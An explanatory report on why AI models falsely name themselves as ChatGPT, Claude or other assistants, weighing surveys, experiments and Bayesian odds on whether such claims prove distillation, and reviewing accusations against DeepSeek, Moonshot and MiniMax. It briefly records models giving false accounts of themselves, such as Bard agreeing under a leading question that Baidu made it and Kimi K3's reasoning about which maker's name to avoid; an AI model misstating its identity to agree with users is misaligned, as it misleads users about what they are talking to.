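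*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes an Ai2 tool that searches a model's full training data, including the post-training examples, for passages that match an answer word for word. If OLMo's self-introduction as ChatGPT appeared only in the post-training data, that would be strong evidence that OLMo learned it there. However, a common sentence is likely to appear in the web text too, and a match doesn't prove that the model learned the sentence from that document. The decisive test would be to repeat OLMo's post-training with the same questions but without any answers from OpenAI's models.

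### What the surveys counted

*Some models don't identify with their official name*, from March 2026, covered 102 models with 56 questions each, some repeated, in English and Chinese. The later survey of 190 models used eight questions in eight languages, each asked five times, for 320 answers per model. Both surveys accessed most or all of their models through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. They used no system prompt and left out providers that appeared to add a hidden one.

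In the March survey, 38 of 102 models (37%) named another assistant at least once, compared with about 60% in the later survey. The March survey's introduction gives the number as 36 and its results give 38, but only 38 adds up to 102 with the 64 models that always identified themselves correctly. In 2024, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* reported identity confusion in seven of 27 models (25.93%).

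It would be easy to read these figures as a steady increase, but they depend heavily on how many times the testers asked. If a model gives a wrong name in a fraction *q* of its answers, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* answers is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

A model that answers wrongly 0.5% of the time has a 24% chance of giving at least one wrong answer in 56 and an 80% chance in 320. The later survey also included more languages, which gave the models more opportunities to fail.

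The share of wrong answers is a better measure. In the later survey it was about 8%, pooled over all models and languages. Since the median model was wrong less than 1% of the time, a minority of models must have produced most of the errors. ZenMux, a company that resells access to AI models, found a similar pattern in a newer test, *Data Explorer*. It asked 48 models in ten languages who they were, and 8.2% of the 50,700 answers named another company. More than half of these came from three models: Meituan's LongCat 2.5 Preview, Tencent's Hy3 Preview and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

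Some models name ChatGPT even in their reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest error rate in the March survey, at 77%, and one of its reasoning texts included "As ChatGPT, I should respond with a polite, informative answer". The survey searched both the reasoning and the answers for other assistants' names, so its rates may include cases where the user would have seen no false claim.

How confidently a model states its identity does not indicate whether it is correct. When the tester asked some models how they would respond to being told their real name, Qwen3.5 Plus immediately corrected itself. Kimi K2 Thinking replied that its identity was a property of its weights and could not be changed by persuasion. Kimi K2.5 was sceptical in one conversation, but in another it conceded that it couldn't inspect its own weights to check.

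The company hosting a model can also affect how often it gives a wrong name. In the later survey, Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names significantly more often through Google's cloud service than through Anthropic's own API. The researcher had excluded providers that seemed to add hidden text, so the cause is unclear.

### Errors by language

The 190 surveyed models gave the fewest wrong names when asked in English and the most when asked in Japanese. ZenMux's models, however, identified themselves correctly most often in Simplified Chinese (90.7%), followed by Traditional Chinese and English (87.6%), and least often in Korean (80.7%). Chinese companies made 28 of those 48 models, so Simplified Chinese may have ranked first because most of the developers wrote their identity examples in it.

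The results for individual models support this explanation. The table gives the share of answers in which each model identified itself correctly in three of ZenMux's ten languages, and the company it most often named by mistake across all ten.

| Model | Simplified Chinese | English | French | Most common wrong maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Hy3 Preview | 98.2% | 59.1% | 0.9% | Anthropic (29.2% of all answers) |
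| ByteDance Doubao Seed 2.0 Code | 97.3% | 57.3% | 10.0% | OpenAI (28.7%) |
| Z.ai GLM-5.1 | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.1% | Google (25.0%) |
| Meituan LongCat 2.5 Preview | 55.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | Anthropic (41.2%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 47.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | OpenAI (77.1%) |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.3% | 100% | 100% | DeepSeek (2.6%) |

The five Chinese models did best in Simplified Chinese, while Claude Opus 4.8 did worst in it. The survey of 190 models also found that Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models often gave wrong names in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. No developer has published enough of its identity examples to confirm that the language of those examples explains these differences.

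Weak language skills are a poor explanation, at least for Claude. Opus 4.8 identified itself correctly in 99.1% of its answers in Traditional Chinese, but only 67.3% in Simplified Chinese. These are two scripts for the same language, and a model that understands one will usually understand the other. But mainland China uses Simplified Chinese, so text by and about DeepSeek and Qwen is mostly in that script. Tencent's Hy3 showed the opposite pattern, with 98.2% correct in Simplified Chinese and 64.5% in Traditional.

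The wrong names also fit the idea that models default to naming assistants that are common in the language of the question. Opus 4.8 named DeepSeek in 2.6% of its answers across all languages combined. If all of those answers were in Simplified Chinese, they would make up about a quarter of its answers in that language. Tencent's Hy3 sometimes named the Russian company Yandex or the Korean company Naver. ZenMux's list of wrong names doesn't separate them by language, but these answers were presumably in Russian and Korean.

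Local assistants explain only some of the errors. OpenAI was the company most often wrongly named as the model's maker in all ten of ZenMux's languages. A model with no firm identity in French may rely on what it learned from English text.

### From ChatGPT to several names

The researcher who surveyed 190 models believes that virtually every assistant in the period after ChatGPT's release would say OpenAI had made it. By 2026 there were several common answers. Most models in the survey that gave a wrong name called themselves ChatGPT or Claude.

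Moonshot AI's Kimi models are the clearest example of the change. When Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude in about 95% to 100% of cases, so they had evidently learned a particular identity. Whether this points to distillation is a separate question. Perceptron Mk1 seems to have learned no particular identity. It gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but those names were spread over more than a dozen assistants, and the most frequent one made up less than half.

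OpenAI still leads in ZenMux's totals. Other companies' models named OpenAI in 1,537 answers and Anthropic in about 1,200. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone gave 771 of the OpenAI answers, and without that model Anthropic would lead comfortably. Because adding or removing a single model can change the order, it is risky to call any one name the default in 2026.

One Claude model, asked in Chinese which company had developed it, answered that it was Qwen, from Alibaba Cloud. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered one Chinese question by calling itself ChatGPT and another by saying that DeepSeek had made it. Chinese web text that contains several assistants' names is a simpler explanation than copying, which would require Anthropic to have copied both ChatGPT and DeepSeek for its Chinese answers.

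A few answers contain the names of older assistants. One OpenAI model, asked in French what the user should call it, suggested Google Assistant. A Mistral model said in Japanese that it had no name and was "simply called 'Bing'". These names would be hard to explain as traces of recent distillation, but easy if a model picks a name from all the assistants in its training text.

The survey of 190 models also included leading questions of the form "Are you Claude?", using the names of ten real assistants and three invented ones to detect models that agree with everything. Models answered yes most often for Qwen, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Hardly any answered yes for Mistral or Llama. Fame alone can't explain the difference, because Llama is one of the best-known names in AI. People have mostly used Llama as a base for other models, so the web may contain few conversations in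 which an assistant introduces itself as Llama.

Models have increasingly claimed, falsely, to be Claude, which fits the earlier prediction that the default name would change as other assistants became common on the web. But developers may also have started to train on Claude's answers instead of ChatGPT's, which would produce the same change, so counts of the names models give can't distinguish between the two explanations.

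### Newer models are not always better

If developers were steadily solving the problem, a later model from the same company should make fewer mistakes. ZenMux's results include several pairs that allow a rough comparison of how often each model identified itself correctly:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8: 95.5% | Claude Opus 5.5: 100% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1: 64.2% | GLM-5.3 Prime: 98.5% |
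| xAI | Grok 4.3: 100% | Grok 4.7: 94.3% |
| MiniMax | M3: 96.3% | M3.1 Flash: 39.7% |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash: 96.6% | V4.1 Flash: 8.4% |

Some pairs compare models of different sizes, and the service that runs a model may add a system prompt with its name. The figures also count refusals and vague answers as failures. For example, MiniMax M3.1 Flash named OpenAI in 18.4% of its answers, but more often gave no usable identity. The difference between DeepSeek's two Flash models is harder to attribute to these factors. The earlier one named OpenAI in 2.2% of its answers, and the later one in 77.1%.

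A default identity can therefore return after a developer has apparently corrected it. A new model usually starts from new pretraining and new example conversations, so its developer has to teach it the name again. DeepSeek may have left identity examples out of V4.1 Flash's training data, or included too few to outweigh the rest. It might also rely on a system prompt in its own app to tell the model its name.

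The wrong name a model gives can also change between versions. In tests from 2025, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 called itself Claude half the time. GLM-5.1 more often named Google, and the GLM-5.3 models rarely named any other company. Someone who saw only one of these versions could easily draw the wrong conclusion about how Z.ai trains its models.

### Guessing who wrote a text

The test of GLM-4.5 comes from *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether models can recognise their own writing. The researchers had ten models write 100 texts each, of about 500 words, and then showed every text to every model with a list of the ten possible authors, which produced 10,000 guesses. A second set used texts of about 100 words.

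Four of the ten models belonged to the GPT or Claude families, so these families had written 40% of the texts. However, 97.7% of the guesses for the longer texts and 94.0% for the shorter ones named a model from these families. Overall accuracy was between 10% and 11%, about the same as random guessing. Only four models ever named themselves as the author of a longer text.

Guessing who wrote an essay is a different task from stating an identity. A model that answers "Who are you?" speaks in the assistant role and can repeat a name from its post-training. To name an essay's author, it has to judge the writing or choose the most plausible candidate from a list. When Bai and colleagues asked the same models who they were, ten times each, all except GLM named the right family every time. So most of the models could name their own family but rarely or never chose themselves as the author.

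The study adds evidence that models associate AI writing with GPT and Claude even when post-training has taught them another name. The researchers examined the written reasoning of four models, which often described GPT, Claude and Gemini as top-tier systems and linked good writing to them. This suggests that the association comes more from these systems' reputations than from recognition of their style. For example, GPT-5 attributed the phrase "not merely" to Claude when judging a text by Gemini, although Gemini used that phrase the most in this experiment and Claude used it much less.

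Bai and colleagues mention training data and distillation as possible causes of the preference, but tested neither. The forced choice may also have exaggerated the preference, because a model that doesn't recognise a text's style has little basis for choosing except the names in the list, and the GPT and Claude names are probably the most familiar. The result therefore helps show which names models default to, but it can't identify the source of any model's training data.

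### The right maker and the wrong version

In its reasoning, GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a possible author on the grounds that OpenAI had not released it yet. Its training text apparently predated the release.

OpenAI's o3-pro, a reasoning model from 2025, made a related mistake. When a developer asked it through the API what model it was, with the instructions field empty, it replied that it was ChatGPT, built by OpenAI "using the GPT-4 architecture". OpenAI did make o3-pro and offer it in ChatGPT, but the model named a predecessor instead of itself. According to the developer, the older o1-pro seemed to make the same mistake.

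People on OpenAI's forum disagreed about the cause. The developer suspected that OpenAI had reused training data from GPT-4. One reply blamed a hidden system message, and another said that API developers should supply an identity themselves. Training text usually contains little about a model that has not yet been released, which would be enough to explain o3-pro's answer.

The same gap affects other companies' models. If one of them says it is GPT-4, it may name that version only because people wrote about GPT-4 more than any other OpenAI model. OpenAI's own models can also give the wrong version, and a developer who trains on their answers will pass the mistake on.

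## How much a claim to be ChatGPT says about distillation

When a model that OpenAI did not make says it is ChatGPT, many people conclude that its developer trained it on ChatGPT's answers. This inference became famous after DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024. On 27 December, Samuel Müller wrote on X that the model "seems to be trained on ChatGPT outputs" because it had told him it was ChatGPT, according to Maginative's *deepseek v3 achieves frontier ai performance at a fraction of the cost*. In TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT, and I think that's all the proof*, a journalist asked DeepSeek's chatbot whether it was smarter than Gemini, and its reply included the words "comparing me (which is ChatGPT) to Gemini". He thought this might be conclusive evidence. When a colleague asked the chatbot whether it was ChatGPT, it said no and gave its correct name and maker.

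Not everyone draws this conclusion. In a 2024 survey of 208 language model users, reported in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, only 30% blamed such mistakes on plagiarism, while 36% blamed wrong information in the training data and 34% blamed errors in the model's design or operation.

Training on ChatGPT's answers can make a model claim to be ChatGPT. But the claim is good evidence of such training only if a model without it would rarely say the same.

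### Other routes to the same words

Web contamination, which xAI blamed for Grok's refusal, requires nothing from the developer except training on a recent crawl.

A developer can also download ChatGPT answers that others have collected. WildChat and HC3 are two such collections, and HC3 also includes people's answers for comparison. iFlytek gave a similar explanation for Spark, saying it had used a common dataset. A developer that uses such a collection has chosen to train on ChatGPT's text but has not collected anything from OpenAI, so this is not deliberate distillation.

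A model can learn to call itself ChatGPT indirectly, through synthetic data. If a developer trains a new model on 100,000 example conversations written by an open model that sometimes calls itself ChatGPT, the new model may learn the habit even though its developer never used anything from OpenAI. In *who do llms self identify as*, the survey of 190 models, Nvidia's Nemotron models mostly called themselves Qwen or ChatGPT when they gave a wrong name. Training on answers from Qwen models could produce this mixture, but the survey did not cover Nemotron's training data.

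Some developers start from another company's open model and only fine-tune it, training it further on their own examples. The new model keeps the old one's identity unless the fine-tuning replaces it. A Taiwanese news article by 林 (2026), *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, mentions the small versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's output. If one of these gave a wrong name, the error could come from Alibaba's or Meta's original training or from DeepSeek's fine-tuning.

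A model can also give a false name that it did not learn in training, because the company that runs it may have put a name in a system prompt that users can't see. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, the survey from March 2026, left out 25 models because every available provider added hidden text. The later survey detected such text by sending very short messages such as "hi" and checking whether the provider counted more than ten tokens. One line is often enough to change a model's answer. *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, a study from July 2026, used system prompts such as "You are Claude" to test 38 combinations of model and false identity across seven models. In 29 of them, the model accepted the false identity in at least 90% of runs.

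A leading question can have the same effect. When a user asked Google's chatbot Bard in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it, Bard said yes. It then denied that Google had developed it and repeated the claim about Baidu when the user switched to English. Lehr and colleagues found that some names are easier to suggest than others. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were more easily confused about whether they were Claude than about whether they were each other.

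Finally, the answer may come from a different model. In September 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, of sending some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not reply to a query sent outside office hours, 林 reports. If the accusation is true, a Kimi user could read "I'm Claude" in an answer that Claude wrote. Similarly, if a company forwarded requests to OpenAI, its answers could include a claim to be ChatGPT.

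### Bayes' rule and three invented cases

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on the probability of a hypothesis. Let *D* be the hypothesis that the developer deliberately distilled the assistant its model claims to be, and *E* the evidence. In odds form, the rule is

P(*D* | *E*) / P(not *D* | *E*) = [P(*D*) / P(not *D*)] × [P(*E* | *D*) / P(*E* | not *D*)].

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which express how likely the hypothesis seemed before the evidence. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is large only if the evidence is much more common when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

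Each case below starts from a 30% probability of deliberate distillation, or odds of 0.3 to 0.7. All the probabilities are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if distilled | Probability if not distilled | Likelihood ratio | Probability of distillation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model claims to be ChatGPT | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 42% |
| The model steadily claims to be a rarer assistant | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 87% |
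| The model does not claim to be ChatGPT | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 23% |

For the ChatGPT claim, the prior odds are about 0.43. Multiplying them by 1.7 gives 0.71, or a probability of 42%. The claim makes distillation somewhat more likely, but still less likely than not. A steady claim to be a rarer assistant is much stronger evidence, even though a distilled model makes it less often (30% of the time instead of 50%), because a model would very seldom make it for any other reason.

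The result also depends on what the accusation is. Someone who says "they trained on ChatGPT" may mean that the developer collected ChatGPT's answers itself, or only that it chose to train on them, whether it collected or downloaded them. Suppose that a fifth of the developers that did not distil ChatGPT trained on a public collection of its answers, and that half of their models claim to be ChatGPT. Suppose also that a quarter of the models from the remaining four-fifths do so because of the web, a system prompt or some other cause. This gives the 0.3 in the table, since 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3. After a claim to be ChatGPT, the probability that the developer collected the answers itself is 42%, and the probability that it chose to train on them, from either source, is 61%.

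More screenshots of the same model calling itself ChatGPT add little evidence for distillation, because a model that has learned to do this will do it for a thousand users, however it learned to. A hundred reports establish that the behavior is real, but they are hardly better evidence of its cause than ten.

### Measured rates

An experiment in *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* provides real numbers to compare with the invented ones. The researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions, with one set from each of several assistants and one written by people. They deleted every example that mentioned a model or an AI company, trained open models on each set, and asked each trained model 22 questions about its identity, eight times each.

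They first tested the base version of Ai2's OLMo 3 32B. Before any of this training it claimed to be a GPT model in 25.6% of its answers and Claude in 4.0%. The other rates depended on who had written the answers used in training:

| Identity claimed | After training on people's answers | After training on the assistant's answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 45.5% | 70.5% (GPT-4o) | 1.5 |
| Claude | 2.8% | 52.8% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 19 |

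These ratios are close to the invented 1.7 and 15. From a prior of 30%, the measured ratios would raise the probability of distillation to 40% and 89%. But they compare one model's answers under different training, while the likelihood ratio in an accusation compares many developers with different data and methods, so they can't directly substitute for it. The researchers also did each training run only once, so a repeat could give somewhat different figures.

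The model claimed to be a GPT model in 45.5% of its answers, even though nobody had added any of ChatGPT's text in this training. That figure is the strongest evidence here against the popular inference that a model claiming to be ChatGPT was distilled from it. Learning to answer questions had nearly doubled the rate, much as the earlier calculation predicts for post-training that doesn't name any model. The name must have come from pretraining. OLMo 3's pretraining corpus mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times.

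GPT-4o's answers then raised the rate by another 25 percentage points, even though they didn't contain the name. To test whether style was responsible, the researchers had another model rewrite Claude's answers in broken "caveman" English. This removed nearly all the effect in two of the three models they tried it on. So training on text that merely resembles ChatGPT's, perhaps from a third company's model, could make a model falsely claim to be ChatGPT more often. The researchers consider a model's answers to direct questions about its identity weak evidence of distillation.

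### Why silence says little

If a model never claims to be ChatGPT, the probability of distillation falls from 30% to 23% under the invented figures. A developer that has distilled ChatGPT can easily prevent the claim by searching the collected answers for "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI" and deleting the matches or replacing them with its own names. A commenter on *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* thought this was so easy that he doubted whether distillation was the whole reason Kimi claimed to be Claude.

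A company that distills a rival's model may not find many names to delete from the data. To copy the model's abilities, the company will ask it to solve equations, write programs and use tools. Few of these prompts would lead the model to state its name, and asking it who it is would not help copy those abilities.

The style of the answers can still reveal that a developer distilled another model, as it did with GPT-4o and Claude, but this depends on which model the developer copied. Training on answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3 had little effect on what OLMo 3 called itself. The researchers suggest that a model has to recognise the style from its pretraining text, and that GPT-5.5 writes less like the older ChatGPT, whose answers are common on the web. If so, distilling OpenAI's newest model is less likely to make a model falsely claim to be ChatGPT than distilling GPT-4o.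 The effect also varied among models that had already been post-trained, and Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed.

Developers can remove the claim after release, too. On 17 July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 said it was Claude in 4 of 10 runs with no system prompt. When the same researchers retested it on 20 July, it called itself Kimi in all 10 runs, and 40 further samples produced no claims to be Claude. They suspected that Moonshot had changed something on its servers. Earlier, iFlytek's Spark had stopped naming OpenAI and begun answering every question about its identity with the same correct introduction. Neither correction changed what the company had used to train the model, so the absence of the claim today is weak evidence about the training data.

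### DeepSeek's claims and its explanation

Early reports differed on how often DeepSeek-V3 called itself ChatGPT. Müller saw it in about a fifth of his attempts and said that the question had to begin with a lower-case "w". Lucas Beyer, another user on X, got the claim in five of eight attempts on the same day, according to Neowin's *deepseek v3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be chatgpt*. At a true rate of 20%, five or more claims in eight attempts would happen only about 1% of the time, so the two men probably used different wording or settings. The March 2026 survey found that V3 named another assistant in 16% of its responses. When V3 claimed to be ChatGPT, it sometimes added details such as "based on the GPT-4 architecture", which it could have learned from the web along with the name.

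In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, built on V3's base model. Reports that month suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train it. To many people, V3's claims to be ChatGPT seemed to confirm this, but V3 came out about two years after ChatGPT, when web contamination was already widespread. V3's claims are therefore much closer to the weak case in the table than to the strong one.

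DeepSeek gave its own explanation in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. According to the supplementary information to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek trained V3-Base, the base model of both V3 and R1, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. The supplement adds that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learned indirectly. DeepSeek also said it did not intentionally include OpenAI's outputs in the cooldown, the last part of pretraining, when developers often switch to better text.

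In this report's terms, DeepSeek admits web contamination and denies using synthetic data in pretraining. If this is true, the contamination is enough to explain why the model calls itself ChatGPT, provided post-training did not thoroughly teach it another name. The base version of DeepSeek's later V3.1 also fits this account, since it wrote OpenAI's boilerplate before any post-training.

However, the statement covers only the pretraining of V3-Base. The model that called itself ChatGPT was the finished V3, which had also been through post-training. The statement does not specify who or what wrote the example conversations for that stage. If some of them contained ChatGPT's answers, the popular inference would be right even if the statement about the base model is true.

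DeepSeek separately told the R1 paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. This denial covers R1's worked solutions to problems in subjects such as mathematics. But R1 also learned from other kinds of examples, which DeepSeek reused from V3's post-training data. These would normally include questions about who the assistant is. So neither denial covers the examples that matter most for what a model calls itself.

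Outside researchers took the denial about reasoning seriously. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. But results from other laboratories that had repeated parts of the work suggested to him that DeepSeek's method could produce strong reasoning without them. This is a good argument about where R1's abilities came from, but it has no bearing on why V3 called itself ChatGPT, since a model can repeat a name without reasoning well.

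Nobody outside DeepSeek can check the statement about V3-Base, because the company has not published the corpus. It also hasn't said how many pages contain OpenAI answers. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives the company a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. According to the report, DeepSeek does not explain whether it crawled the text itself or took it from existing public datasets, and does not fully describe the data used between V3 and R1.

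DeepSeek's denial is weak evidence, because a company that had distilled ChatGPT would probably deny it too. Its remark about the web pages is more credible, because measurements of public crawls show the same thing. The remark and the measurements make an innocent explanation of V3's claims entirely possible, but they don't show that it is the right one.

### An early attempt to find the cause

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* was an early attempt to separate the possible causes by experiment. In 2024, it tested 27 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta and many from Chinese companies, with 77 questions about identity and found identity confusion in seven. The most common mistake was naming the wrong creator, in 63% of the cases.

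The researchers then compared six of these models with the models they had claimed to be, leaving out the seventh, Hailuo AI, because it had no API. If a model said it was ChatGPT, for example, the researchers gave it and ChatGPT the same questions from HC3 and measured how often each used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They treated these frequencies as coordinates and calculated the distance between the two models. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 were only 0.9 apart, so the researchers expected a disguised copy to be similarly close to its original.

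The confused models were clearly different from the ones they claimed to be. The researchers concluded that the false claims were hallucinations, or confident errors, and did not come from reuse or copying. A repackaged ChatGPT should write like ChatGPT, so this was a reasonable answer to a common suspicion at the time. When Spark named OpenAI, for example, people speculated that iFlytek was simply selling ChatGPT under another name.

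However, the comparison can't rule out distillation, because a model that learns from some of ChatGPT's answers is still a different model with its own pretraining and habits. Alpaca might well have passed the same test as an original model, even though Stanford's researchers openly distilled it. Parts of speech are also a crude measure. Some unrelated models, such as DeepSeek's and Yi-34B from the Chinese company 01.AI, looked similar on one set of questions and different on another.

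The researchers also assumed that the developers were acting in good faith, and explicitly excluded cases in which a company uses another provider's API and claims the result as its own. The study therefore isn't evidence that developers of confused models have not distilled ChatGPT. Some of its figures are also inconsistent. The number of confused models among the 12 proprietary ones is two in the text but three in a table. The study is still useful evidence that a model can claim to be ChatGPT without being a renamed copy of it.

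### When the claim is consistent and specific

Web text is a much less convincing explanation when a model keeps giving a wrong name that isn't the most common one. Moonshot's Kimi models are the best example, since about 95% or more of the wrong names that three of them gave were Claude. If those names had come from ordinary web text, ChatGPT should have appeared often.

Before any fine-tuning, OLMo 3's base model named an AI model in half of its answers. About 51% of those names were GPT and 8% were Claude. Kimi's pretraining text may have contained a larger share of Claude's text, but it would have to be very different from OLMo 3's to produce 95% by itself.

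Filtering might explain part of the difference. Because "I am ChatGPT" is a well-known embarrassment, developers may train their models specifically not to say it and leave other names alone. *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* raises this possibility and concludes that a claim to be Claude would then be weaker evidence of distillation. It also reports researcher Ryan Greenblatt's finding that Kimi K3's hidden reasoning mentioned avoiding OpenAI's name as its creator three times as often as Anthropic's. But if every GPT answer were removed from OLMo 3's results, Claude would still make up only about 16% of the remaining names, so something else must have favoured Claude in Kimi's training.

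Specific details can strengthen the argument, but they can also come from sources other than distillation. Greenblatt also found that when he wrote the beginning of K3's reply, K3 would continue with exact names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which Anthropic uses to identify model versions in its API. A model that had only read news articles about Claude would be less likely to produce one. However, Claude models never give these names when they describe themselves, so K3 can't have learned them by copying Claude's self-introductions. It could have learned them from records of requests to Anthropic's API, which a company distilling Claude would have, or from public code that calls the API.

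K3 differed from Claude in other behaviour. It accepted the instruction "You are Claude" in only five of ten runs, though most of the other models accepted such instructions almost every time. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced honest answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its responses, compared with 11% for K3. By contrast, *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) found that the earlier Kimi K2 resembled Claude in its phrasing and use of tools more than other companies' models did. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) also directly accused Moonshot of distillation, as US agencies later did, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026). These accusations are separate from what Kimi says about itself, and anyone who finds them credible should start from a prior well above 30%.

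Claude's mistakes about its identity are a useful test of the argument based on Kimi's. Claude models have said in Chinese that they were Qwen, and one answered a Russian question by calling itself DeepSeek-V3, made by DeepSeek. That answer named a rarer assistant than ChatGPT and included the correct maker and a version number. The reasoning applied to Kimi would also suggest that Anthropic distilled two Chinese companies' models, which few people believe. Hidden system prompts are not a good explanation either, because the two Claude models the researcher checked gave wrong names about equally often through Anthropic's own API.

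Other large developers' models also misidentify themselves. An OpenAI model said in Chinese that Anthropic had developed it, and a Google model said in Japanese that it was GPT-4o. When Krishna and Jain questioned models indirectly, most of those that named the wrong maker named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Models name rivals too often for a single such answer to prove distillation, even if it includes a version number.

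But Claude's mistakes are spread over ChatGPT, Qwen and DeepSeek and occur mainly in Chinese, as we would expect if they came from web text. Kimi called itself Claude in English as well, with hardly any other names mixed in. Claude's mistakes therefore show that an unusual name doesn't always indicate distillation, but they don't weaken most of the case about Kimi.

It should still make us less confident about the 0.02 in the table. If a model not distilled from a rarer assistant has a 10% chance of steadily claiming to be that assistant, rather than 2%, the likelihood ratio falls from 15 to 3, and a prior of 30% rises to 56% instead of 87%. We can't determine from the surveys which figure is closer, because researchers don't know which developers distilled.

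Even a steady claim is better evidence about the text a model was trained on than about who collected it. In the experiment with OLMo 3, training on 1,000 of Claude's answers, with every mention of Claude removed, was enough to make the model call itself Claude most of the time. A developer could get that many answers from a public dataset, or similar ones from another model that already writes like Claude. Kimi's answers are good evidence that Moonshot trained on a substantial amount of text from Claude or in its style, but they can't show whether Moonshot collected that text from Anthropic.

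## What better evidence of deliberate distillation looks like

A developer that collects a rival's answers on purpose leaves traces in the rival's server records and in its own finished model. Web contamination can leave traces only in the model, because a crawler sends the rival no requests. Server records are therefore the most direct evidence of deliberate distillation an accuser can have. But the accuser controls those records, and American companies have so far published only summaries of them.

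### Anthropic's records

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies allegedly got access through resellers.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the requests sought | Grounds for naming the developer |
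|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies on political subjects that would satisfy Chinese censors | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning with tools, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

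No single request would have looked suspicious. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which any customer might send, but which became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations. MiniMax's alleged behaviour is especially hard to explain innocently, because when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

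Anthropic published only totals, the kinds of technical evidence it had used, and one prompt that approximates the real ones, although it wrote that it was publishing its statement "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". It did not release account records, network addresses or any of the answers. Publishing them could have helped distillers avoid detection, but without them nobody outside Anthropic can check who was behind the accounts. In the same statement, Anthropic argues for restricting China's access to advanced chips, so it had an interest in the matter beyond its own losses.

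Even with accurate records, it may be hard to tell which requests came from a particular developer. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The records also don't show what happens to an answer after it leaves Anthropic's servers. A developer might train on the answers, or only use them to compare Claude with its own model. If the developer uses Claude to grade answers, its model can learn from the grades without seeing any text that Claude wrote.

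The number of recorded requests is also a poor predictor of what a model calls itself. MiniMax allegedly made more than 80 times as many requests as DeepSeek, but its M3 model identified itself correctly in 96.3% of ZenMux's tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash usually named OpenAI, even though DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have been more than enough to teach a model Claude's name, judging by the experiment in which 1,000 answers did so.

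### OpenAI's allegations against DeepSeek

OpenAI's public case against DeepSeek began with much less detail. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had used distillation to train its reasoning model. An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that companies in China and elsewhere were "constantly trying to distill" leading American models. The remark was not about any particular model.

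OpenAI made more specific allegations in a memo to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically, and had got around OpenAI's access restrictions through third-party routers that hid where requests came from. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, adds that the memo described the use of unauthorised resellers.

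OpenAI released the memo but not the account records behind it, so readers could not test the company's conclusion. Much of the memo concerned conduct that OpenAI said had continued over the previous year. But DeepSeek-V3 was already calling itself ChatGPT in December 2024, so requests sent in 2025 can't have taught it to do that.

DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the memo, The News reported. DeepSeek had earlier denied that R1 learned from OpenAI's reasoning examples, but that denial did not cover everything in the memo.

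### What followed
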